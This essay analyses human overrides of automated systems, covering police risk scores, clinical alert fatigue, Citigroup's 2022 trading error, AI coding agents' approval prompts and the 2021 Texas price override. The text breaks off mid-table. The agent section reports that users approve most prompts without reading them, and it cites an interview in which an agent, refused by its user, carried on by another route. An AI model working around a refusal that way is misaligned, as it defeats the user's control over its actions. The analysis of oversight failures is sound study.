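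The Star's *An algorithm told police she was safe. Then her husband killed her* (2024) describes how police in Madrid assessed Lobna Hemid's risk in 2022. An officer entered the answers to 35 yes-or-no questions, VioGén rated her risk as low, and the police accepted the rating. She went home without further protection, and her husband killed her seven weeks later. The rating was badly wrong, but it is harder to tell whether an officer using independent judgement would have raised it, because that depends on what the officer knew beyond the 35 answers.

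High agreement in these systems also results partly from their design. The official who can override the score, or a close colleague, has usually supplied its inputs. An officer who senses danger may answer "yes" to a question when unsure, which can raise the score without an override. In VioGén, the override described in these reports works only upwards, so the figure also leaves out officers who thought the score was too high. A judge who receives a score that other people calculated has more room to disagree with it.

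### Automation bias, and what an override rate can prove

Automation bias, or deferring to a machine against other evidence, can lead people to act on a wrong output or to do nothing because the machine has given no warning. Martínez Cristóbal attributes it to heavy caseloads, time pressure, fear of blame and a belief that numbers are objective. He concludes that the human oversight required by the EU's AI Act does not work in practice. But he relies on laws, audits and earlier research, and does not compare what officials decide with and without an algorithm's score.

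A low override rate alone is not evidence of automation bias. If an algorithm is right 95% of the time, a perfect operator would override it in 5% of cases, but so would an operator who picked 5% of cases at random. The table shows what different operators would do with 2,000 yes-or-no outputs, 100 of which are wrong.

| Operator | Overrides | Errors corrected | Right outputs spoiled | Wrong results at the end |
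|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accepts everything | 0 | 0 | 0 | 100 |
| Overrides only the wrong outputs | 100 | 100 | 0 | 0 |
| Overrides 5% at random | 100 | 5 | 95 | 190 |
| Catches most errors but overrides freely | 400 | 80 | 320 | 340 |

The last operator corrects 80% of the algorithm's errors but still more than triples the number of wrong results. A court or company that counted only the errors its staff caught would rate this operator highly. Override rates can also mislead, since they did not predict which judges did well in Angelova and colleagues' data.

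Even the algorithm's error rate is hard to state for a risk score. AlgorithmWatch reports that 82% of RisCanvi's predictions of reoffending were wrong in data from 2014, which means that 18% of the prisoners it flagged did reoffend. If about 11% of all prisoners reoffend, the flagged group is still higher-risk, so the 82% figure alone doesn't show that validators should reject most of the predictions. A validator who confirms the label may be agreeing only that the prisoner belongs to a higher-risk group. Scrutiny should focus on what the prison does to someone because of the label.

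To detect automation bias, researchers need cases in which the output was wrong and the operator had evidence against it. The faulty child-welfare scores in Allegheny County came close to meeting these conditions, and workers followed many, but not all, of the wrong labels. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi find no evidence that judges rely too heavily on algorithms, and they cite research on sentencing in Virginia in which the influence of the recommendations fell over time. Most of these studies come from the United States, though, and a judge with the final say can disagree more easily than a police officer on a night shift.

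Some evidence supports keeping the override in systems like the Catalan one. *Model Multiplicity and Predictive Arbitrariness in Recidivism Risk Assessment* (2026), a paper about RisCanvi, cites recent work in which assessments were most accurate when trained professionals used a structured tool and could overrule it. This suggests that a small number of well-chosen overrides can help, though an adherence rate of 95% is not evidence either way.

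### Sales forecasts, stock and markdowns

Companies can check whether an override was right more easily than courts can. If a planner raises a sales forecast from 1,000 to 1,300 and the company sells 1,250, it can calculate both the software's error and the planner's. The selective-outcome problem is much smaller here, but it remains because a shop that orders too little never learns how much it could have sold.

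*Effective Forecasting and Judgmental Adjustments* (Fildes, Goodwin and colleagues, 2009) draws on more than 60,000 forecasts and outcomes from four companies whose planners routinely adjusted the software's figures. Large adjustments tended to improve accuracy, while small ones often made it worse. Downward adjustments helped much more reliably than upward ones, which were too optimistic and more often went in the wrong direction.

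The difference between large and small changes makes sense if planners make them for different reasons. Suppose monthly sales of a shampoo normally vary by 150 bottles around a forecast of 1,000. A planner who raises the forecast to 1,030 because it looks a little low is making a change smaller than the normal variation. A planner who cuts it to 400 because a supermarket chain has cancelled its order is using information that the sales history could not include. Upward changes are more open to wishful thinking, since a planner may hear about a promotion from the sales team, which hopes it will succeed.

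*Field Experiment on the Profit Implications of Merchants' Discretionary Power to Override Data-Driven Decision-Making Tools* (Kesavan and Kushwaha, 2020) reports an experiment at a car parts retailer that compared results when merchants could override the company's software with results when they could not. Overrides reduced profit by nearly 6% overall. They raised profit on products whose sales were still growing but lowered it on mature and declining products.

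A new product has a short sales history, so the software has little to learn from, while a merchant may know which new car models will soon need the part. For a product with ten years of steady sales, the merchant can add much less. This is some of the better evidence that people help where a model has little data. It is harder to apply to emergencies, because the merchants had time to think, knew the trade well and had seen many product launches before, even if the software had no record of that particular product.

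At the fashion chain Zara, software recommended markdown prices for clearance sales and managers decided whether to use them. Caro and de Tejada Cuenca (2023), in *Believing in Analytics*, studied seven of these sales campaigns. Managers followed the recommendation more often, and made smaller changes to it, when the software predicted that an item would sell out before the campaign ended. The researchers suggest this was because managers could easily see unsold stock and sales, while the revenue the software was meant to raise was less visible. When they had many prices to set, managers of Zara's own stores departed from the recommendations more often, while franchise managers tended, if anything, to follow them more.

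Zara then tried two measures that drew managers' attention to revenue. Managers followed the software more often and revenue rose, which suggests that many of the earlier overrides had reduced revenue. Those managers may have had a reasonable aim that differed from the software's, such as keeping the stockroom from filling up. The omitted-payoff problem therefore exists in shops as well as courts, but a company can resolve it by telling its managers which aim comes first.

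The pattern is similar in hiring. Angelova and colleagues cite a study by Hoffman, Kahn and Li (2018) in which managers who often overrode a hiring test made worse hires. If those managers had been using better information than the test, their hires should have been better.

### A limited budget of overrides

If many overrides do harm, an organisation could give each operator a fixed number of overrides to use when they choose. *Budgeting Discretion* (Pokharel, Das and Fowler, 2026) works out when an operator should use them. Its example is a caseworker who places homeless households. The standard rule gives the better housing to the most vulnerable household, but sometimes another household would benefit more. The caseworker can override the rule up to *K* times in *T* decisions.

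The best policy is to override only if the gain is at least as large as the value of saving the override for later:

override now if gain ≥ (expected future value with *k* overrides left) − (expected future value with *k* − 1 left)

Suppose the caseworker has one override and two decisions to make. In half of all decisions an override would gain nothing, in a quarter it would gain 2 points of welfare, and in a quarter it would gain 10. Saving the override for the last decision is worth 0.25 × 2 + 0.25 × 10 = 3 points on average, so the caseworker should use it on the first decision if the gain is 10, but not if it is 2. With three decisions to go, the gain needed to justify using the override rises to 4.75, because there are more chances that a 10 will turn up. At the last decision, any gain justifies using it.

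Pokharel and colleagues prove that the units in which gains are measured do not affect how often the caseworker should override. If every gain in the example were a thousand times larger, the threshold would be too, and the caseworker would override equally often. The shape of the distribution does matter. The caseworker should use the overrides early and routinely if all the gains are similar, because there is little point in waiting, but should save overrides if most gains are small and a few are enormous.

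The paper compares this model with records from homelessness services in St. Louis. Caseworkers departed from the usual rule to assign scarce housing more often when places had just become free, as the model predicts. These departures were also most common on Mondays and early in the financial year. The researchers call these findings descriptive, since staffing and the timing of new cases could produce the same pattern. The caseworkers also had no formal budget, and the researchers inferred the usual rule from the data. The comparison therefore does not show whether imposing a budget would improve decisions.

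A budget for overrides limits the damage that a weak judge can do and discourages the small adjustments that made sales forecasts worse. But the model assumes that operators can see how much each override would gain. The weaker judges in Angelova and colleagues' study could not tell useful overrides from harmful ones, so they would have used a small budget on the wrong people. An equal budget for everyone would also restrict the few judges who beat the algorithm. Giving judges with good records a larger budget would be better in principle, but the estimates for individual judges were too imprecise to support this.

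Emergencies are a bigger problem because the mathematics relies on gains arriving independently, and in a flood or a blackout they bunch together, as the requests from Waymo's cars did. A caseworker with five overrides for the month would use them up in the first hour, and one who was saving them for something worse might use none. An organisation that adopts a budget should therefore apply it only to overrides of individual cases in normal conditions and leave operators free to stop the whole system.

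### Giving less advice

A designer can also limit the algorithm's advice instead of the operator's overrides. Of 53 articles that compared people alone, an algorithm alone and people with an algorithm's help, only 16 found that the people with help did best, according to *Designing Algorithmic Recommendations to Achieve Human–AI Complementarity* (McLaughlin and Spiess, 2024).

In an online experiment, each participant made 25 hiring decisions about imaginary applicants with advice from a randomly chosen type of algorithm. The most successful type was designed on the assumption that people would take its advice only when they were unsure, so it focused on cases in which it could change a decision for the better. People who used it did better than both people without help and the best algorithm on its own.

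This approach addresses a weakness of most recommendation systems, whose designers aim for the most accurate advice and give little thought to what people will do with it. But it depends on knowing where people tend to go wrong, which McLaughlin and Spiess propose to learn from records of their past mistakes. No such records exist for an event that nobody has faced before, so the designer would not know when to give the operator advice and when to withhold it.

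## Warnings and approval prompts that people click through

In most of the cases so far, software acted on its own and a person had to decide to step in. Other systems warn the person or ask for approval before a risky action. Prescribing software warns a doctor that two drugs interact, a bank's trading system warns that an order is unusually large, and an AI coding agent asks permission before it deletes a file. The person no longer has to notice the danger unaided. But most of these warnings and requests concern harmless actions, and people who see hundreds of them learn to click through them without reading.

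A doctor overrides a warning by dismissing it, while a user overrides an AI agent by refusing its proposed action. In both cases, the easy click, whether to dismiss the warning or approve the action, lets the action go ahead.

### Four kinds of block

Blocks differ in what a person has to do to get past them.

| Block | What it takes to go ahead | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Soft block | One click | A trader dismisses a warning about a large order |
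| Block that demands a reason | A reason, picked from a list or typed | A doctor selects "will monitor" |
| Block that needs a second person | Someone else's approval | A child-welfare worker in Allegheny County asks a supervisor before screening out a "mandatory" case |
| Hard block | Nothing the user can do | A trading system cancels any order above a fixed size |

Having to give a reason for an override may make people think, but it can also become one more click. *Appropriateness of Overridden Alerts in Computerized Physician Order Entry* (Poly, Islam and colleagues, 2020) reviewed 23 studies of hospital alerts, and the reasons doctors gave for overriding them included "other" with nothing typed after it.

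Requiring a second person's approval helps only if the software blocks the action until that person approves it. At Citigroup, a risk committee was supposed to approve changes to a size limit in a system that quotes prices to clients. The Bank of England's Prudential Regulation Authority (PRA) found that traders, who didn't know they needed this approval, made about 985 changes without it between January 2020 and February 2021. Only 31 of the changes raised the limit, but the committee saw none of them beforehand.

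A hard block works even if nobody reads it, but it also stops unusual actions that are right. Severe pesticide poisoning, for example, can require many times the normal dose of the antidote atropine, and a hard limit based on ordinary patients would stop a doctor from prescribing that much.

### What doctors do with prescribing alerts

Hospitals have the longest record of people dismissing warnings. *Exploring Alert Fatigue, Mitigation Strategies, and Enhancing Drug-Drug Interaction Alert Acceptance* (O'Sullivan, Starkey and Pirmohamed, 2025) reviewed 44 studies of drug interaction alerts. Doctors and other staff overrode 79.8% of the alerts overall, and between 55.4% and 95.7% in individual studies. A review of 16 studies, *Override rate of drug-drug interaction alerts in clinical decision support systems* (2024), put the figure at 90%. *Characterization and validation of electronic medical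 record data for pharmacoepidemiologic research* counted 850,672 medication alerts in 2023, about 2,300 a day, and staff overrode 98% of them.

Researchers assess whether overrides were appropriate by having pharmacists or doctors compare the patient's chart with published guidelines. In the studies that Poly and colleagues reviewed, the share of overrides judged appropriate ranged from 29.4% to 100%, and from 0% to 95% for interaction alerts alone.

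Two of those studies took place in intensive care at around the same time. In one, doctors overrode about 87% of interaction alerts, and reviewers judged none of the overrides appropriate. In the other, doctors overrode 91.9%, and reviewers judged 82% of the overrides appropriate. Some of the gap in those judgments may come from stricter criteria in the first study, but an override rate of around 90% is a poor measure of how well doctors are deciding.

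The type of alert matters too. An outpatient study by Nanji and colleagues, which Poly and colleagues include, reported the override rate and the share of inappropriate overrides for several types. Multiplying the two gives the share of alerts that doctors wrongly dismissed.

| Alert | Overridden | Overrides judged appropriate | Wrongly dismissed per 100 alerts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Duplicate drug | 28.6% | 82% | 5 |
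| Allergy | 77.4% | 92% | 6 |
| Drug not on the preferred list | 85% | 57% | 37 |
| Unsuitable for the patient's age | 79% | 39% | 48 |
| Drug interaction | 60.2% | 12% | 53 |
| Kidney function | 78% | 12% | 69 |

Doctors overrode allergy alerts more often than interaction alerts, but they wrongly dismissed only about a ninth as many allergy alerts as interaction alerts. A hospital that looked only at override rates would mistakenly worry more about allergy alerts.

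Doctors who override an alert may still follow its advice. *An Evaluation of Drug-Drug Interaction Alerts Produced by Clinical Decision Support Systems* (Alanazi, Alalawi and Aldosari, 2023) reports that doctors at a Saudi hospital overrode about 92% of 7,098 interaction alerts in 2020. The most common reason they gave was "will monitor as recommended" (33%), followed by "will adjust the dose as recommended" (27.1%). In about 60% of the overrides, the doctor prescribed the drug but said they would take the precaution in the alert. These reasons don't show whether the doctors did so, and some may have chosen "will monitor" because it was convenient to click.

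Wrongly dismissing a warning sometimes hurts patients. Five of the 23 studies in Poly and colleagues' review looked at this harm, and all five reported more injuries from drugs.

### Alert fatigue, or bad alerts

Alert fatigue is the habit of dismissing warnings after seeing too many that did not matter. A doctor with alert fatigue dismisses important warnings along with the rest because clicking has become automatic.

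Most researchers who write about alert fatigue have not measured it. *Alert fatigue measurement in clinical decision support* (Ray, Wilson and colleagues, 2026) examined 22 systematic reviews and found only one that defined how to tell whether fatigue was present, which it did by the number of alerts. The others mostly reported how many alerts appeared and how many of them doctors overrode or accepted.

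As with the Spanish risk scores, the override rate alone doesn't show whether doctors are judging alerts well. If only 100 of 1,000 alerts call for a different prescription, a doctor who judges every alert correctly overrides the other 900, a rate of 90%. A doctor who dismisses 90% of alerts without reading them has the same override rate but misses about 90 of the 100 that matter.

Ray and colleagues suggest measuring fatigue as a lasting fall in the share of alerts that doctors answer appropriately, compared with a period before the alerts piled up, though nobody has yet tested this measure. They also point out that a tired doctor should dismiss all types of alert at a similar rate. Nanji and colleagues' results don't fit that pattern, since dismissal rates ranged from 24.4% to 85% across alert types. Perhaps those doctors underestimated the danger in interaction alerts in particular, or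 the alerts explained it badly, and fatigue was not the cause. If so, the hospital should make the severity clearer, and showing fewer alerts might not help.

Users are sometimes right to dismiss an alert. *A Systematic Approach to Screen, Identify, and Correct Malfunctioning Interruptive Alerts* describes an alert meant to remind hospital doctors to check which medicines a new patient takes at home. It also appeared when an outpatient clinician merely opened the patient's record. The hospital study *Clinical–pharmaceutical assessment of medication CDSS alerts* reports that most alerts were rated appropriate in content, but many were irrelevant to the patient.

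### Fewer alerts, or harder ones

Hospitals have tried to solve the problem by removing alerts of little value. In the 2024 review of 16 studies, doctors still overrode most alerts after changes that had greatly reduced the number. The override rate is a poor measure of such changes because it can stay high even when they help. If 950 of 1,000 alerts are useless and the hospital removes 500 of those, a doctor who overrides only the useless ones will still override 90%, down from 95%. But the doctor has half as many interruptions, and one alert in ten now matters instead of one in twenty.

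Doctors override narrowly targeted alerts less often. *Analyzing the impact of pharmacogenomics-guided nonsteroidal anti-inflammatory drug alerts in clinical practice* covers alerts about anti-inflammatory painkillers for patients whose genes make them slow to break the drugs down. Doctors overrode 882 of the 2,361 alerts, or 37%. The rate stayed between 34% and 40% every year from 2020 to 2024, with no sign of growing alert fatigue.

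Most of those overrides were understandable because the patient had taken such a painkiller before. Doctors overrode 60% of the alerts for these patients and 4% for the others (37 of 949, calculated from the study's figures). They evidently read the alerts and weighed them against what they knew about the patient. They may still have been too confident, since a patient can tolerate a drug for a while and be harmed later.

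Another option is to show warnings only when the doctor asks for them. The hospital whose alerts were often irrelevant had set up part of its system this way, with a button that checks the prescription. This avoids interruptions, but a doctor in a hurry may not press the button.

Hospitals can also make some alerts hard, meaning that the prescriber cannot override them. Poly and colleagues cite evidence that this may reduce inappropriate overrides if hospitals do it sparingly. Used too widely, hard alerts would block many suitable prescriptions. In the outpatient figures, a hard block would have prevented about 6 unsuitable prescriptions per 100 allergy alerts but stopped about 71 suitable ones, because allergy records are sometimes wrong and many patients have already taken the drug safely. Per 100 kidney alerts, it would have prevented about 69 unsuitable prescriptions and stopped about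 9 suitable ones. Those nine patients would still need their medicine, so in practice a second person would have to be able to lift the block quickly.

### Citigroup's 711 warnings

On 2 May 2022, a public holiday in the UK, a Citigroup trader in London meant to sell a basket of European shares worth US$58 million. The trader typed 58 million into the units field instead of the value field. Each unit was worth about US$7,700, so the order came to US$444 billion. The FCA and the PRA describe what followed in their May 2024 notices, which fined the bank £27.8 million and £33.9 million respectively.

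The trader did check the order, but the data feed for the field that normally displayed its value was down. The software used a price of −1 for each unit instead, so the field read −58,000,000, which looked like the intended amount. Other fields displayed the true value, but the trader didn't look at them.

At 08:56 a pop-up listed 711 warnings, of which only the first 18 were visible without scrolling. The list mixed 65 hard-block warnings with soft ones, and the pop-up had two buttons, "Override soft warnings" and "Cancel all". The trader chose the override without reading the whole list. The basket as a whole also exceeded a soft limit of US$100 million, but because of the missing data, the message at the bottom of the list showed only that the total could not be found.

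The system's hard blocks applied to each company's shares separately, cancelling any order worth more than US$2 billion or for more than 200 million shares. They stopped 58 of the 349 orders and let the rest through, although 58 impossible orders were good evidence that the whole basket was a mistake.

| Stage | Value |
|---|---|
| Order the trader intended | US$58 million |
| Order the trader entered | US$444 billion |
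| Stopped by hard blocks on single shares | US$248 billion |
| Stopped because of missing data or closed markets | US$7 billion |
| Sent to the trading algorithm | US$189 billion |
| Suspended by the algorithm's own controls | US$163 billion |
| Sold | US$1.4 billion |

Both regulators criticised the design of the pop-up, but the trader also clicked "OK" in a second window, where a short final confirmation message correctly showed the total, about US$196 billion. Someone who has just checked an order and believes it is correct may treat the last window as a formality, however clear it is.

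Citigroup had some warning that its traders clicked through pop-ups. In November 2020, a trader on the same desk closed a pop-up that turned out to be important, and explained that traders saw it often. Three months earlier, the bank's auditors had reported that nobody checked whether traders were right to override soft limits.

Staff whose job was to watch the trading also failed to stop the order. The usual team was on leave, and the desk covering for it did not act on 284 alerts about large orders. Another team's software filtered out most of the alerts, and its email arrived 20 minutes after the order was over. The trader found the mistake at 09:07, after seeing an unexpected imbalance in the bank's positions, and cancelled the order at 09:10. A leading European share index had fallen by just over 4% within five minutes of the first sales, and the bank lost US$48 million.

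The algorithm probably prevented a much larger loss by selling slowly. It was supposed to spread the sales over the day, so it had sold less than 1% of the US$189 billion when the trader cancelled the order after 14 minutes.

A hard limit on the total value of a basket would have stopped the whole order. Citigroup's New York desk had used one since 2013, but London did not get one until 13 May 2022, eleven days after the error. The new limit is US$4 billion, because a hard block has to allow the largest order a trader might really want to place. This is 69 times the value of the order the trader meant to place, so a smaller error would pass this limit and be caught only by other limits or by someone reading a soft warning.

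### AI agents that ask before they act

AI coding agents write programs and run commands on a user's computer. Many ask for approval before they run a command or change a file. The agents' developers can count every click, which gives unusually large samples of how people respond to these prompts.

Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) studied the company's agent, Claude Code, which at the time asked for approval of each action by default. People with fewer than 50 sessions let it run without any approval in about 20% of sessions, while people with around 750 sessions did so in over 40%.

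Experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9% of turns compared with about 5% for new users. A turn runs from when the agent starts working until it stops. Anthropic's explanation is that people stop approving each step and instead watch the work, ready to intervene. In the terms used earlier, they move from being in the loop to being on the loop.

The rise in interruptions suggests that many experienced users are still paying attention, but it is weaker evidence that they would stop something dangerous. Users most often interrupted to supply technical information or corrections (32%) or because the agent was slow, stuck or doing too much (17%). An interruption comes after the agent has started, and a command that deletes files can finish before anyone reads it. The people who reach 750 sessions may also have been more willing to trust the agent from the start, so the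 figures don't prove that experience changed them.

Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (August 2026) reported that users approved 97% of permission prompts and that 25% of sessions started with the prompts switched off. However, when the agent presented plans for whole tasks, users rejected 39% of the plans. A plan is easier to judge than a line of code, and it comes up less often. Users may also reject a plan because they prefer another approach, not because they see danger in it.

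A 97% approval rate is as ambiguous as a doctor's override rate, because most of the commands are probably harmless. To separate carelessness from good judgement, Anthropic had a research firm hire 1,053 professional testers and replace one prompt in each session with a clearly dangerous command. Of the testers, 143 (13.6%) refused it. The refusal rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts.

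That fall is close to what Ray and colleagues would count as fatigue. But each tester saw only one dangerous prompt, so the comparison is between different people, and those who got through 50 prompts may have clicked quickly from the start. The testers also had none of their own files at risk in the test environment, which probably made them less careful. Anthropic published the results when it replaced most prompts with an automated check, so it had an interest in showing that people review prompts badly.

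*Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2026) gives an illustrative sample of 10,000 actions by OpenAI's coding agent, of which 720 would have stopped to ask the user. The paper also reports that a sizeable minority of users inside OpenAI had allowed every command beginning with "python" to run without approval. Such a command can run almost any program, so those users had in effect switched off most of the protection.

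*Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) analysed 290 reports of agents harming users' files. In 80 of them the user had turned on automatic approval, and in 31 the user had approved a prompt that didn't make the effect clear. For example, a request to run a script called setup.py looks routine, but the script can contain anything. The reports cover only cases that went wrong, so they do not show how often automatic approval causes harm.

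Refusing a prompt may not stop the agent. A user interviewed for *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026) refused several requests, but the agent carried on another way. The user could not tell whether it was still staying within the limit the refusals were meant to set. If software applies each refusal to only one command, the person has to refuse every variation, and one careless approval lets the action through.

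### How many prompts a person can read

Suppose an agent asks for approval 1,000 times in a month, and two of the requests are dangerous. A user who reads one request in ten, and always recognises danger when reading, will catch an average of 0.2 dangerous requests and has an 81% chance of missing both. Reading those 100 requests still takes 50 minutes at 30 seconds each.

A developer could let most harmless actions through and ask only about the 20 that look riskiest. If people then read 80% of the requests, as assumed in the table, it would take them eight minutes a month.

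| Design | Requests | Dangerous ones shown | Share read | Dangerous ones caught, on average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ask about everything | 1,000 | 2 | 10% | 0.2 |
| Ask about the riskiest | 20 | 2 | 80% | 1.6 |
| Same, but the selection misses one | 20 | 1 | 80% | 0.8 |
| Same as the second row, but people read no more than before | 20 | 2 | 10% | 0.2 |

Asking only about selected actions catches four times as many dangers as asking about everything, even if the selection misses half of them. This gain depends on people reading more when they are asked less, and the evidence for that is only suggestive. The testers refused more dangerous commands early in a session, and doctors accepted most of the narrowly targeted painkiller alerts, though those alerts may also have been better than ordinary ones. *From Delegation to Action Approval* (2026), a study with developers, proposes the hypothesis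 that people review less closely as requests accumulate, but leaves it to be tested.

If a developer uses past accidents to decide which actions need approval, the software may never show the user a new kind of dangerous action, in which case the user's chance of catching it falls from one in ten to zero. A better test is whether anyone can undo the action. Deleting the only copy of a database is irreversible whatever the reason for it, so the software can request approval without detecting what has gone wrong. Such requests might also be rare enough for users to read. Anthropic estimates that only 0.8% of the actions agents take through its public interface appear irreversible.

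## Ending an override and repairing what went wrong

An override that ends late can cost far more than one that starts late, which usually leaves people facing a bad price for an hour or two. In February 2021, Texas regulators ordered the wholesale price of electricity raised to its legal maximum while much of the state was without power. The forced power cuts ended after almost three days, but the price stayed at the maximum for another 33 hours. The state's market monitor put the excess cost at $16 billion. The regulators had not stated clearly in either of their two orders when normal pricing should return.

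An end condition is easiest to agree on before the override starts. Once the override is running, whoever ends it takes the blame if the problem returns, while extending it by a day may attract little notice. Anyone who profits from the override also has a reason to ask for more time. Other people need to know when it will end so they can plan. A driver who knows that a fare cap lasts until midnight can decide whether to start work at ten or wait until the cap ends.

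### Expiry, measurement and renewal

A fixed expiry ends the override at a set time, even if everyone has forgotten about it. Texas law limits a state agency's emergency rule to 120 days, with one renewal of up to 60 days, according to the Supreme Court of Texas in *Public Utility Commission of Texas v. Luminant Energy Company LLC* (2024). But whoever sets the limit has to guess how long the emergency will last, and the 120-day limit did not protect against a price order that cost billions of dollars in four days.

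An override that ends when a measured condition is met can adapt to the event. In New South Wales, the limit on surge fares lasts until other transport is in place and demand falls. This works only if the override doesn't distort the measurement. In June 2022, Australia's cap on electricity prices led generators to withdraw supply, which kept the uncapped prices high when they had to fall before the cap could end.

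The third possibility is that someone has to decide again whether to continue the override. If they forget, the default determines whether it ends too early or lasts too long.

Suppose a fare cap lapses after two hours unless staff renew it, and they miss 5% of renewals. An emergency that lasts seven hours needs three renewals, which leaves a 14% chance that surge fares return while people are still trying to leave. With a four-hour limit, the same emergency needs one renewal and the chance falls to 5%. But if staff forget to lift the cap after a false alarm, it stays on for four hours instead of two. The shorter limit suits a company with a watch desk staffed all night, while a company that has to phone a local manager is better off with the longer one.

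### Texas in February 2021

The Electric Reliability Council of Texas (ERCOT) runs the state's main grid and its wholesale market, under the supervision of the Public Utility Commission. Generators there earn money only from the electricity they sell. A formula raises the price as spare capacity shrinks, to attract more supply. The maximum in February 2021 was $9,000 per megawatt-hour. The price before the blackout was about $50, according to KUT's *ERCOT kept prices high during the blackout per the governor's instructions* (2022).

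A winter storm reached Texas over the weekend of 14 February and froze almost half the state's generating equipment. Early on Monday, ERCOT ordered rolling power cuts. The grid then ran at or below 59.4 hertz for just over four minutes. After nine minutes it would have collapsed, and it might have stayed down for weeks or months.

The price should have been at its maximum while homes were without power, but at times it was only about $1,200. Cutting people off removed their demand, and ERCOT was also holding some power in reserve to keep the grid stable. ERCOT believed that, because of those reserves, the formula set prices as if the cuts had stopped. The formula's designers had assumed that reserves would be low in a severe shortage, but some remained during the storm.

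That evening the commission ordered ERCOT to make prices reflect the cuts, and ERCOT's staff entered a value by hand that brought the price to $9,000. The commission also told ERCOT to correct the prices it had already set, but withdrew that instruction the next day.

The commission had to suspend another override, a lower price cap meant to protect buyers after a long run of high prices. This cap was set at $2,000 or 50 times the price of natural gas, whichever was greater. S&P Global (2021) gives the gas price on 17 February as $359, which would have raised the lower cap to $17,950, nearly twice the high cap.

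The price came down as follows:

- **17 February, 23:55** ERCOT withdraws its last instruction to cut customers off.
- **18 February, 00:15** Staff begin to write a notice to the market.
- **06:45** They discuss the draft with the commission's chair, DeAnn Walker, and the market monitor.
- **07:46** The notice announces that the highest level of emergency will last at least through Friday morning's peak.
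- **19 February, about 09:00** The price is still almost $9,000.
- **14:00** It is below $5, as Watson (2021) reported that day.

The price therefore stayed at $9,000 for nearly eight hours after the cuts before ERCOT told the market what it intended to do. Staff had been discussing the risks since the previous evening, but the override would continue until somebody removed the number.

### The case for keeping the price high

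Potomac Economics (2021), the firm that monitors the market for the commission, argued that the order covered only the period of forced cuts and that ERCOT should have lowered the price at 23:55 on 17 February. Bill Magness, then ERCOT's chief executive, told legislators that "it was not an error" and that ERCOT had deliberately kept the price up (Magness, 2021, *Texas House State Affairs Committee*).

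He gave practical reasons for keeping the price high. Throughout the storm, power plants had restarted and then broken down again. Forecast demand for Thursday and Friday mornings exceeded the available supply. Many homes were still waiting for repair crews, so nobody could say when their demand would return. Factories that had shut down because of the price could all restart as soon as it fell. A high price encouraged plants to keep running and factories to restart slowly.

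In court a year later, Magness also described political pressure. According to KUT, he testified that Walker had passed on a message from the governor that the state could not go back into rolling cuts. The governor's office had earlier said that the governor was not involved in the decision on prices.

Potomac Economics' figures weaken the argument about supply. ERCOT had more generation online than it needed, offered at well below $9,000, and had to compensate plants for the profit they lost by not producing more at that price. If the worry was that plants would shut down, ERCOT could have instructed them to stay on and covered their costs, as it normally does when it needs a plant for reliability. The risk from returning factories is harder to dismiss, and the monitor's letter does not address it. The price's fall to under $5 on Friday doesn't settle the matter, because the weather had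 warmed by then.

The orders could support both positions. They required prices to account for customer demand "that is being shed", which suggests that the override should end with the cuts. Yet the commission later told the Texas Supreme Court that the orders had expired when the market returned to normal on 19 February. The commission would have prevented the dispute by stating in the orders whether the override ended with the last instruction to cut customers or with the end of the emergency alert.

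### The refusal to reprice

The monitor asked the commission to correct the prices for those 33 hours, but the commission declined on 5 March 2021. Its new chair, Arthur D'Andrea, said people had made decisions at those prices that they would not otherwise have made, and that "it's nearly impossible to unscramble this sort of egg" (Watson, reporting on the meeting). He also warned that a correction meant to protect consumers could bankrupt a cooperative or a city.

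Less than $16 billion was at stake. Many buyers owned power plants or had fixed their prices in advance, so a higher market price cost them little. Potomac Economics calculated that its recommendations would change ERCOT's bills by $5.1 billion, including $900 million for a separate error in the price of reserves.

Companies without that protection still had large losses. Brazos Electric, a cooperative, filed for bankruptcy after receiving a $1.9 billion bill for the storm. Luminant, which generates and buys power, said it had lost a net $1 billion from buying at $9,000, and it challenged the orders themselves.

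In March 2023, the Texas Court of Appeals, Third District, ruled for Luminant in *Luminant Energy Company LLC v. Public Utility Commission of Texas*. Under state law, competition should set electricity prices "to the greatest extent feasible", and the court held the commission had no authority to set them by order. Haynes Boone's *ERCOT Winter Storm Uri Repricing Decision from Third Court of Appeals* warned that the ruling might require new bills for most of the storm, not just the last 33 hours.

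The Texas Supreme Court reversed the ruling on 14 June 2024. It held that the same law also makes the commission responsible for a reliable grid, and that the commission, not a court, decides when reliability has to come before competition. It declined to consider whether the high price or the power cuts had saved the grid. The decision also did not settle when the price should have come down, because Luminant had challenged the commission's power to issue the orders.

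The court rejected the claim that repricing was impossible. ERCOT's rules allow it to recalculate bills for the whole market, and it had done so just before the storm. According to the law firm Reed Smith, the result was that the regulators could reprice but did not have to.

### The rule Texas has now

The state legislature has since required an emergency pricing programme, and the Texas Utilities Code's *Wholesale Pricing Procedures* requires the commission to set the criteria for ending it. *Section 4* of ERCOT's market rules, on day-ahead operations, gives the details. Generators can now offer power at up to $5,000 in the day-ahead market and $2,000 in real time. The system-wide energy price can still reach $5,000 in a real-time shortage, according to Gilman's *ERCOT RTC+B Market Redesign FAQ Part II* (2025).

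If that price reaches $5,000 for a total of 12 hours within any 24-hour period, the cap drops to $2,000. The lower cap stays in place until 24 hours after it began or 24 hours after the energy emergency alert ends, whichever is later. If the alert returns within those 24 hours, the count starts again.

If this rule had applied to a price held at the maximum from the evening of 15 February 2021, the price would have fallen to $2,000 or less on the morning of the 16th. The cap would have lasted until about the morning of the 20th, longer than the 2021 override did, but a late end now costs buyers much less because the override lowers the price instead of raising it. The risk is now to supply, as it was in Australia. To limit that risk, ERCOT reimburses generators for running costs above the cap and charges buyers in proportion to the power they use.

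The Public Utility Commission of Texas' *Order Adopting Amendments to 16 TAC §25.509* records a long argument over when the programme should end. The draft set a minimum of 72 hours. Industrial consumers asked for 120, because broken plants may need more than three days to return reliably. Power companies asked for 24, which the commission adopted. Several parties also wanted the programme to end when forced cuts ended, which is how the monitor had read the 2021 order. The commission tied it to the emergency alert instead, which is closer to what ERCOT did. It declined to add a power to change the duration in extraordinary circumstances, saying it already had that power.

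The rule combines a minimum duration, an end set by a measurement, and the option of a fresh decision. The alert is a fairly good measure because it depends on the state of the grid, not on the price, which the override has changed.

### Who pays for a repair

When an override comes late or goes on too long, somebody has already paid the wrong price. The usual repairs divide the loss differently.

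| Repair | Example | Who bears the cost | Who gets no help |
|---|---|---|---|
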